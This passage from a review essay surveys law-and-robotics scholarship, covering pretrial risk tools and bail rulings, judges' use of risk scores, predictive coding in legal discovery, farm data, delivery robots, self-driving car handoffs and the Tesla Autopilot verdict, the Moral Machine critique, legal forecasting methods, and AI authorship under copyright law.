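California also divided the authority again, but differently, in another law from 2019, the California Legislature's *California 2019 SB36 Chaptered* (2019). Under this law, the local agency that provides pretrial services selects the tool and must meet requirements on validation and transparency. The Judicial Council lists the agencies that have complied and publishes data on outcomes and possible bias, whereas SB 10 would have had the state approve the tools. Counties therefore make more of the choices in the three examples, and the article's argument still applies even though SB 10, the statute it was about, did not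 take effect.

A California Supreme Court ruling of 30 April 2026 has since limited what a high score can do. The case concerned Gerald Kowalczyk, a homeless man in San Mateo who in 2021 used a credit card he had found on the ground to buy a $7 cheeseburger. He had more than 60 earlier convictions and scored in the highest risk category. A judge set bail at $75,000, then revoked it when he asked for a lower amount. The Supreme Court ruled that judges may not set bail at a sum the accused can prove is impossible to pay. The Marshall Project's *Did the California Supreme Court Just Remake the State's Bail System?* (2026) explains that prosecutors who want to hold someone must also show that the case fits one of a few categories in the state constitution, mostly for violent offences. A risk score may still serve as evidence, but a high score does not make a petty theft count as a violent offence.

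It is unclear whether judges will change their habits. The same court ruled in 2021 that judges could not use bail to detain people simply for being poor. Researchers at the UCLA School of Law later found no evidence that the ruling had reduced bail amounts, the jail population or the time people spent in jail before trial. The Marshall Project reports that judges often set high bail anyway and declared that they had considered the person's ability to pay.

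### What judges do with the scores

Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, objects that many studies assume without evidence that officials show automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. Researchers have since interviewed judges, and the interviews mostly suggest that judges do not defer to the scores they are given.

Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, 44% of all those who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. Esthappan also spoke to 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors, and observed one of the courts for 50 hours. Hearings most commonly lasted about five minutes. The judges used the scores selectively, to justify harsh decisions that eased the pressures on them. They had too many cases and too few resources, the law required them both to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions,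 and they knew the public was watching. A judge who fears the headlines if a released defendant commits a crime can cite a high score as the reason for detention, but does not have to give a low score equal weight.

Judges in Pennsylvania responded more simply, by ignoring the tool, which was for sentencing rather than bail. Pruss interviewed 15 judges there about it. The tool adds up points for factors such as age, gender and earlier convictions to give a total between 0 and 18, and a person under 21 gets five points for age alone. The judge never sees the total. If it is low or high, the judge sees the words "Additional Information", a prompt to order a background report before sentencing. Judges called the tool "useless" and "a waste of time", including some who strongly supported risk assessment in general.

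According to Pruss, judges were indifferent to the tool for organisational reasons rather than because they distrusted machines. Counties already had their own customs about when to order reports. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed the tool's most controversial parts one by one, leaving judges little to use. Judges had also received poor information about it. The commission's own first analysis found no effect on sentencing.

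Interviews are good at this sort of explanation. Nobody could have learned from the tool's code, or from the statute that required it, that its users would see two words and move on. Interviews are much weaker at showing how common a behavior is. Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15, a response rate of 17%, and suspects that those who agreed knew more about risk tools than their colleagues did. Judges may also describe their own reasoning as more independent than it is. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendation. That doesn't necessarily contradict the interviews, since a judge's decision to release someone can be consistent with a low score even if the score didn't influence it.

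Measuring a score's influence requires case records. A study of Kentucky's courts, which Pruss discusses, found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. A reform intended to reduce detention widened racial gaps and did not increase releases overall. This supports the view of Solow-Niederman and colleagues that a tool's effects depend on the institutions around it. Their examples, however, all end at the choice of threshold and omit how judges respond to the tool. Even if a state chose its proxies, level of testing and thresholds with great care, its judges could still follow the tool for some defendants and not for others.

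### Lawyers and document review

Before an American civil trial, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and there may be millions of them. Law firms increasingly use "predictive coding" to find them. Lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from their marks how to classify the rest. Daniel Kluttz and Deirdre Mulligan studied the practice through long interviews with people who sell such systems and with the legal professionals who decide whether and how to use them. Their article appeared in the same issue of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* as the one on SB 10 (volume 34, issue 3).

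They found that the systems and their vendors were changing the relationship between lawyers and clients, and that lawyers were struggling to work out what their professional duties now required. For example, if 10,000 documents out of a million are relevant and the software finds 80% of them, the other side never receives the remaining 2,000. The lawyer is responsible for that search, but a vendor's engineer may be the only person who understands which relevant documents the software is likely to miss. A lawyer in that position would be a good example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

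In the abstract posted by We Robot, Kluttz and Mulligan propose redesigning the systems lawyers use to draw out lawyers' expertise and let them find out how the machine reached a result. They object to treating lawyers as "relatively passive recipients of system wisdom" who must rely on legal mechanisms outside the system to understand or challenge it. The redesign looks more achievable in document review, where lawyers train the model themselves and can correct it over weeks, than in bail decisions, where a judge gets a finished score and has about five minutes.

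Talking to sellers as well as users was sensible because it shows what each expects the other to be responsible for. But it cannot establish whether predictive coding misses more documents than tired junior lawyers do, or whether a more conversational system would miss fewer. Answering those questions would require running the different methods on the same documents and counting how many each one misses.

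### Farm data

"Reap What You Sow?", by Karen Levy, Solon Barocas and Alexandra Mateescu, is about precision agriculture and the privacy of farm data. In precision agriculture, farmers use satellite positioning, soil sensors and instruments on tractors and harvesters to vary seed, water and fertiliser from one part of a field to the next. George Kantor, who builds agricultural robots at Carnegie Mellon University, led the discussion.

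Laws about personal information may not cover farm data such as a map of crop yields, because it describes soil and maize rather than a person. But the map could show a landlord how much more rent they could charge for a field, or give a grain trader an early view of the harvest. The farmer is also in the unusual position of gathering the data that exposes them.

American farm groups and technology companies agreed in 2014 on principles under which farmers own the information from their farms, but such principles bind a company only if it writes them into its contracts. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, goes further by entitling users of connected machines, including tractors, to obtain the data and pass it to others. The manufacturer can still use the data if the contract allows, and a farmer who needs the tractor may have little power to remove that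 clause.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

Mason Marks's legal analysis compares four kinds of vehicle that bring parcels and meals to the door: drones, self-driving cars, delivery pods and small robots that travel on pavements. The commercial interest is in the "last mile", the final stage of a delivery, which can account for up to 53% of the shipping cost by industry estimates. Marks focused on pavement robots because they were the newest and fastest-growing kind and faced the fewest legal hurdles.

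Manufacturers of pavement robots promise cheaper deliveries, less traffic and help for people who cannot easily get to a shop. Critics expect the robots to block the way for some of the same people, hit those who cannot step aside quickly, and turn public space into a private business asset. The abstract on the We Robot site lists these benefits and harms but gives no measurements of them. Marks draws lessons from the rules for drones and self-driving cars, and proposes legislation to make pavement robots safer and more useful while limiting the privatisation of public space.

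In the United States, state and local governments make most of the rules for these robots, and some states have been permissive. A 2020 Pennsylvania law treats a delivery robot as a pedestrian and allows it to weigh up to 550 pounds empty and travel at up to 12 miles an hour on a pavement. At those limits, it has more than forty times the kinetic energy of a walking adult. Lower limits would make collisions less dangerous, but they would not address Marks's concern about public space, because even a slow robot blocks a wheelchair when it stops on a narrow pavement.

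## Conceptual criticism, forecasting and fiction

Pennsylvania's legislature settled a hard question by comparison when it classed delivery robots as pedestrians. After the two main days in Miami, Grossman wrote in *Math, monsters, and metaphors* that law "proceeds by analogy and metaphor", which makes it important to get the metaphors right. Even careful reasoning from a poor comparison will produce poor rules. Several papers were about the images that lawyers and engineers start from, such as the self-driving car, the runaway trolley and the machine that writes.

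### Handoffs in self-driving cars

In *Through the Handoff Lens*, Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum (2019) compared rival designs for automated driving and asked how each would affect the person in the car, rather than treating the technology as a steady advance from human control to full autonomy, as people often do. A handoff is the transfer of a task or decision from a person to a machine, or back. It can change the person's job even when the machine performs the same function and engineers may regard it as a straight replacement. Once a car steers itself, the human has to watch it steer, and the manufacturer may want a camera to check that the human is watching. Mulligan and Nissenbaum set out the general idea in *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, where they also apply it to software that labels images or predicts what people will do.

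The published article has a fourth author, Wendy Ju, and a new subtitle, "Competing Visions of Autonomous Futures", according to BTLJ's *Complete Volume 35, Issue 3*. The subtitle fits because the article treats its three designs as end points that different companies want, rather than as stages toward a single future.

One design is the fully driverless car. A rider chooses a destination and otherwise has about as much control as a taxi passenger, so it would be hard to blame them for a crash. The drawback is that the company running the car can record every trip and decide where the car will go.

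In a car with advanced driver assistance, software does much of the steering and braking while a human stays at the wheel. The human can take over at any time and usually remains the legal driver. Checking that the driver is alert may mean recording their eyes and hands. Sharing the work this way is the worst arrangement for responsibility, because the person has to answer for a task that the machine is mostly doing. It is an obvious candidate for what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

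Connected cars exchange data with each other and with equipment such as traffic signals. A city could slow one car to ease congestion elsewhere, so some control moves outside the vehicle. The car has to broadcast its position and speed for this to work. After a crash, the fault might lie in another car's message, the road operator's equipment or the software that combined their data.

Goldenfein and colleagues think the interface between person and car largely determines what happens to the user's privacy, autonomy and responsibility. Drivers' accounts give this some support. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), one driver says the system switched itself off in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway. Another complains that Autopilot "dumps me out" whenever things get slightly confusing, and a third says that barely touching the brake pedal turns the system off. The software treats control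 as either on or off, whereas people are used to adjusting their driving continuously. The interviews show that unwanted handoffs happen, but not how often or how many end in a crash.

#### A verdict in Miami

On 25 April 2019, twelve days after the conference closed, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, south of Miami. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed only McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the automatic speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had oversold what it could do.

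In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

McGee, the driver, was not blameless, but the jury looked beyond him and the interface to where Tesla allowed the system to run and what the company had told buyers. A single verdict does not establish a general rule, and two California juries had found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023.

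The handoff model tracks everyone whose role changes when software takes over a task, so the jury could have used it to identify whom to consider, but not to choose 33% instead of 10% or 60%. That choice required evidence about the particular car, road and driver.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) spreads responsibility even more widely, among government, regulators, manufacturers and drivers. It also notes that analysis after a crash misses the moment-to-moment interaction between driver and car. Its solution is to study how much in control drivers feel under different ways of sharing control with the car. In one of these, full authority switches between driver and car depending on whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel. Such studies could improve the interface before anyone is hurt, but a driver who feels in control may still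 be unable to react in time.

### The Moral Machine

The trolley problem is a thought experiment that Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Thomson developed in 1976. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it to another track, where it will kill one. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab turned this into the Moral Machine, an online game about a self-driving car that is going to crash, for example because its brakes have failed. Each user sees about 13 scenarios and chooses between two outcomes in each. The scenarios vary the number of deaths and whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, humans or animals, male or female, young or old, fit or large. Some pedestrians are crossing illegally, and the characters include doctors, businesspeople, homeless people and "criminals".

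Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, based on about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Users most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared the young in roughly three out of four choices between young and old, and also tended to favour fit people and people of high status.

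In *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019), the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques calls many of these results morally repugnant and faults the questions as well as the answers. She accepts the familiar complaints that such dilemmas are extremely rare and that counting people's preferences does not settle what is right. She then adds her own argument, which has three steps.

She first argues that the categories do not measure anyone's value to society. Larry Nassar was a doctor who molested hundreds of young gymnasts. The label "criminal" covers both a mass murderer and somebody convicted of using marijuana. No one could work out a person's total effect on the world either, since a kind doctor might save the life of a future dictator. A car also could not determine any of this from a person's appearance, because some cancer researchers dress like homeless people.

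She then argues that a user who must pick between a large woman and a fit man, knowing nothing else about them, can only choose arbitrarily or from prejudice. By making body size the visible difference, the game also suggests that body size matters.

Her main objection would remain even if the designers removed every irrelevant category. As she puts it, "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". One driver who swerves in a panic sets no pattern, but when every car runs the same instruction, people can learn it and change their behaviour, and its effects fall repeatedly on the same groups. Jaques quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's general point that a series of individually fair transactions can add up to a disaster. Jaques therefore argues that a rule should be judged by the kind of world it would create.

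Jaques considers what would happen if every car followed the same rule about whom to spare. If cars spared children at the expense of the old, children could dart safely about a supermarket car park while cars swerved around them into elderly shoppers. If cars swerved onto the pavement to avoid anyone in the road, it would become safer to walk in the road. If they protected only people who were crossing legally, jaywalking would in effect be punishable by death. She would rather change the setting, with guardrails, better-placed crossings and clear sightlines, so that cars seldom have to choose whom to hit. For the cases that remain, she suggests that leaving the outcome to chance may be fairer than deciding in advance who is hit.

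The car park example is an exaggeration. Jaques endorses the complaint that these dilemmas are extremely rare, and if they are, a rule against the old would hardly ever operate and elderly shoppers would not be "almost certain to be run over". A weaker version of the argument still holds, because the rule would give one group a greater risk of death for no good reason, and everyone would know it. Her test is also less at odds with some of the survey's results than her title suggests. A rule to save the larger number might well pass, since few people can tell beforehand which group they will be in.

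#### The case for asking the public

Awad and colleagues did not claim that a majority vote settles an ethical question. Their best defence is the practical point that rules written by ethicists are useless if the public rejects them and refuses to use the cars. They pointed to a German ethics commission that ruled out any distinction by age in 2017. A government that follows the commission's advice should know that most people seem to disagree, and should expect anger when a car kills a child.

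This is a good reason to measure public opinion, but only if the survey measures it well. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in *Nature* in 2020 that people overwhelmingly chose to have cars treat everyone equally when given that option. Much of the apparent wish to save the young or the rich therefore came from the forced choice. This finding strongly supports the second step of Jaques's argument, but it does not test her main objection, which is about a rule's effects rather than its popularity.

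*The Immoral Machine* (2019) accuses the survey's authors of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about the nature of morality and law, and about what so-called autonomous vehicles can decide.

Grossman reports that Jaques's paper produced a rare moment of nearly universal agreement. "I've been longing for the trolley problem to die," said Robin Murphy. Jaques was milder, saying that philosophers have to take responsibility for what happens "when we leave our tools lying around". Grossman does not mention anyone defending the survey, so the agreement reflects who was in the room more than how the argument would fare against its best opponents.

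### Forecasting for lawyers

*Taking Futures Seriously* (Ballard and Calo, 2019) recommended several methods for imagining what kind of world a rule would create. Companies and defence agencies had used these methods for decades, but lawyers had almost ignored them. Stephanie Ballard is an information scientist.

They had several examples of failed foresight. The American law on the privacy of electronic communications dates from 1986, before the commercial internet, and still reflects that period's assumptions about remote computing. In the 1990s, the Department of Transportation expected driverless cars to run on "smart" roads, like trams, and proposed heavy spending on them. Nevada had to replace its pioneering law on driverless cars after a year. The state had written it with Google's fully autonomous vehicles in mind, but the wording also covered luxury cars that could park themselves.

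Waiting for better information also has a drawback. David Collingridge described the dilemma in 1980. Early on, nobody knows what a technology will do, and by the time they know, people depend on it and companies have money at stake. Cindy Grimm raised the same problem in the discussion, saying that legislators may block something valuable if they act too soon and have to keep revising their laws if they act too late.

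#### How this differs from prediction

A statistical forecast extends past data into the future. An insurer can use one to set car premiums because next year's accidents will mostly resemble last year's. Such forecasts work much less well when something new changes the pattern, as social media did to the internet. Ballard and Calo chose methods that produce several possible futures without assigning them probabilities. These methods are meant to expose assumptions and prompt decisions now, so Ballard and Calo would judge them by how much they help decision-makers, not by whether the futures arrive.

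They tried three methods in sequence on delivery robots, each building on the last.

**Design fiction** uses a story, often with invented documents or products, to show a technology in ordinary life. In the paper's story, set in 2037, a woman called K leaves a prototype at home on the day of a big presentation and orders a robot to fetch it. The case is too heavy to fly, so it travels partly by water. As K walks to work, a pavement robot covered in butterfly stickers projects an advert based on her search for line-dancing classes as a joke gift for a friend. The story suggested three themes to pursue: delivery by water, personalised advertising and customers' choice of robot.

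In scenario planning, which the RAND Corporation pioneered and Shell developed, planners describe contrasting futures and work out how to respond to each. In one of the five scenarios, advertising makes delivery cheap but robots invade people's privacy in public. In another, cities ban the adverts, so delivery costs more, poorer people lose access to it, and somebody sues the cities for violating free speech. In a third, a container ship releases thousands of drones near the shore, which would disrupt the customs system.

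A futures wheel is a diagram with one trend in the middle, its direct effects in a ring around it, and the effects of those effects in further rings. Ballard and Calo put advertising on drones at the centre. In their wheel, three separate direct effects eventually led to greater inequality between neighbourhoods, which marked that inequality as a risk worth watching.

#### What they advised

The seven state laws that Ballard and Calo found were all written for the same machine, a small cart that travels on pavements and crossings. Their weight limits ranged from 50 to 200 pounds, and their speed limits were 7 or 10 miles an hour. A company with a four-legged robot would have to go back to the legislature, and one that wanted to use tunnels or water had no legal way to do so. Ballard and Calo blamed this on lobbying by particular start-ups. They recommended expiry dates for the laws, which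 only one state had adopted, exemptions for trials, and rules that require a result, such as safety, without prescribing a design. They also wanted cities to consider privacy, visual clutter and fairness between neighbourhoods before giving permission, and to look for public benefits such as disaster relief.

This advice is sensible, but it may not depend much on the methods. Companies were already complaining that the Federal Aviation Administration made drone operators keep their aircraft in sight, and the agency didn't propose a general rule for flights beyond that range until August 2025. Expiry dates also give lobbyists another chance at every renewal, which matters if lobbying caused the problem.

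The methods are at least quick, since Ballard and Calo produced their ideas within hours. But there was no comparison group of lawyers who simply talked about delivery robots for the same length of time. The evidence from business is also weak. Shell credits scenario planning for its success in the 1973 oil crisis, but its own account is not evidence of what would have happened without the planning.

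They concede that a futures wheel can contain only what its makers can think of. In the discussion, Grossman wanted to ban drones from advertising and collecting data straight away, "and damn the consequences". Karen Levy replied that other groups of people have much more to fear from drones than annoying adverts. Paul Colhoun raised an issue missing from all five scenarios. He described a delivery robot as "unattended property in motion carrying another person's property" and asked what it may do to defend itself.

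### Science fiction and foreign affairs

Murphy (2019), in *Emerging Legal and Policy Trends in Recent Robot Science Fiction*, looked at popular print fiction from 2013 to 2018 in which robots were essential to the story and the plot depended on a legal or policy question about them. Six works qualified: John Scalzi's *Head On*, Todd McAulty's *The Robots of Gotham*, Annalee Newitz's *Autonomous*, Martha Wells's series *The Murderbot Diaries*, Becky Chambers's *A Closed and Common Orbit* and Ann Leckie's *Provenance*.

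Murphy found four new concerns in them. People may use remotely controlled robots to impersonate others, which is easy to imagine in the world of *Head On*, where people with paralysed bodies live through machines. Robots that can feel may deserve citizenship, or at least protection. A country that outlaws AI may be vulnerable to countries that do not. Weak product liability law may lead to careless programming, which makes robots dangerous and easy to hack.

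The last of these is close to the problem in Terzis's paper on programmers and very different from the *Terminator* plots that Kevin Bankston had complained about at the workshop. Murphy took the four concerns as signs of emerging public worries. Six works cannot show that, because they reflect what six writers found interesting, and Murphy had selected them because their plots involved law or policy. A survey of readers could test whether the public shares the worries. The books are more useful for working through a rule's consequences in detail, much as K's story did for delivery robots.

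We Robot also spent an hour on a paper by Jesse Woo of Kyoto University about AI's influence on international affairs, a much larger subject. Bo's paper on war crimes covers one part of it. A broad overview can help a government notice that decisions about weapons, trade and diplomacy affect one another, but measuring how much AI has changed any of them takes separate research.

### Can a machine be an author?

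Craig and Kerr (2021), in *The Death of the AI Author*, argue that no advance in technology could make a machine an author. Much of the writing on AI and copyright asks whether machines have become sophisticated enough to count as authors, but Craig and Kerr consider the idea a category mistake. In their view, authorship is a way for people to communicate with one another and, in doing so, to develop as individuals and form relationships. A machine seems to qualify only to someone who pictures an author as a solitary genius from whom works simply emerge, a romantic picture that critics had already discredited for humans. This argument will not persuade readers who think copyright exists only to encourage the production of new works. Mizrahi (2019), in *Jack of All Trades, Master of None*, addresses their concern by arguing that denying copyright to machine-made works is unlikely to hold back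 progress in the field, so these works belong in the public domain.

American law has reached a similar result through simpler reasoning. In February 2022, the US Copyright Review Board refused to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", an image that Stephen Thaler said his AI system had made on its own. BarTalk's *The Law of Ownership* (2022) explains that the board relied on earlier decisions limiting copyright to human authors, and also mentions the court that refused a monkey the copyright in its selfie. A federal appeals court upheld the board's refusal in March 2025 based on the wording of the Copyright Act, without a theory of authorship, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. People can still own their own contributions, such as edits or the arrangement of material, but the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing prompts is generally not enough.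 Patent law also requires a human inventor, and BarTalk warns that this may lead companies to keep AI-generated inventions secret. Tabrez Ebrahim, the panel's third speaker, also addressed disclosure in the published version of his paper.
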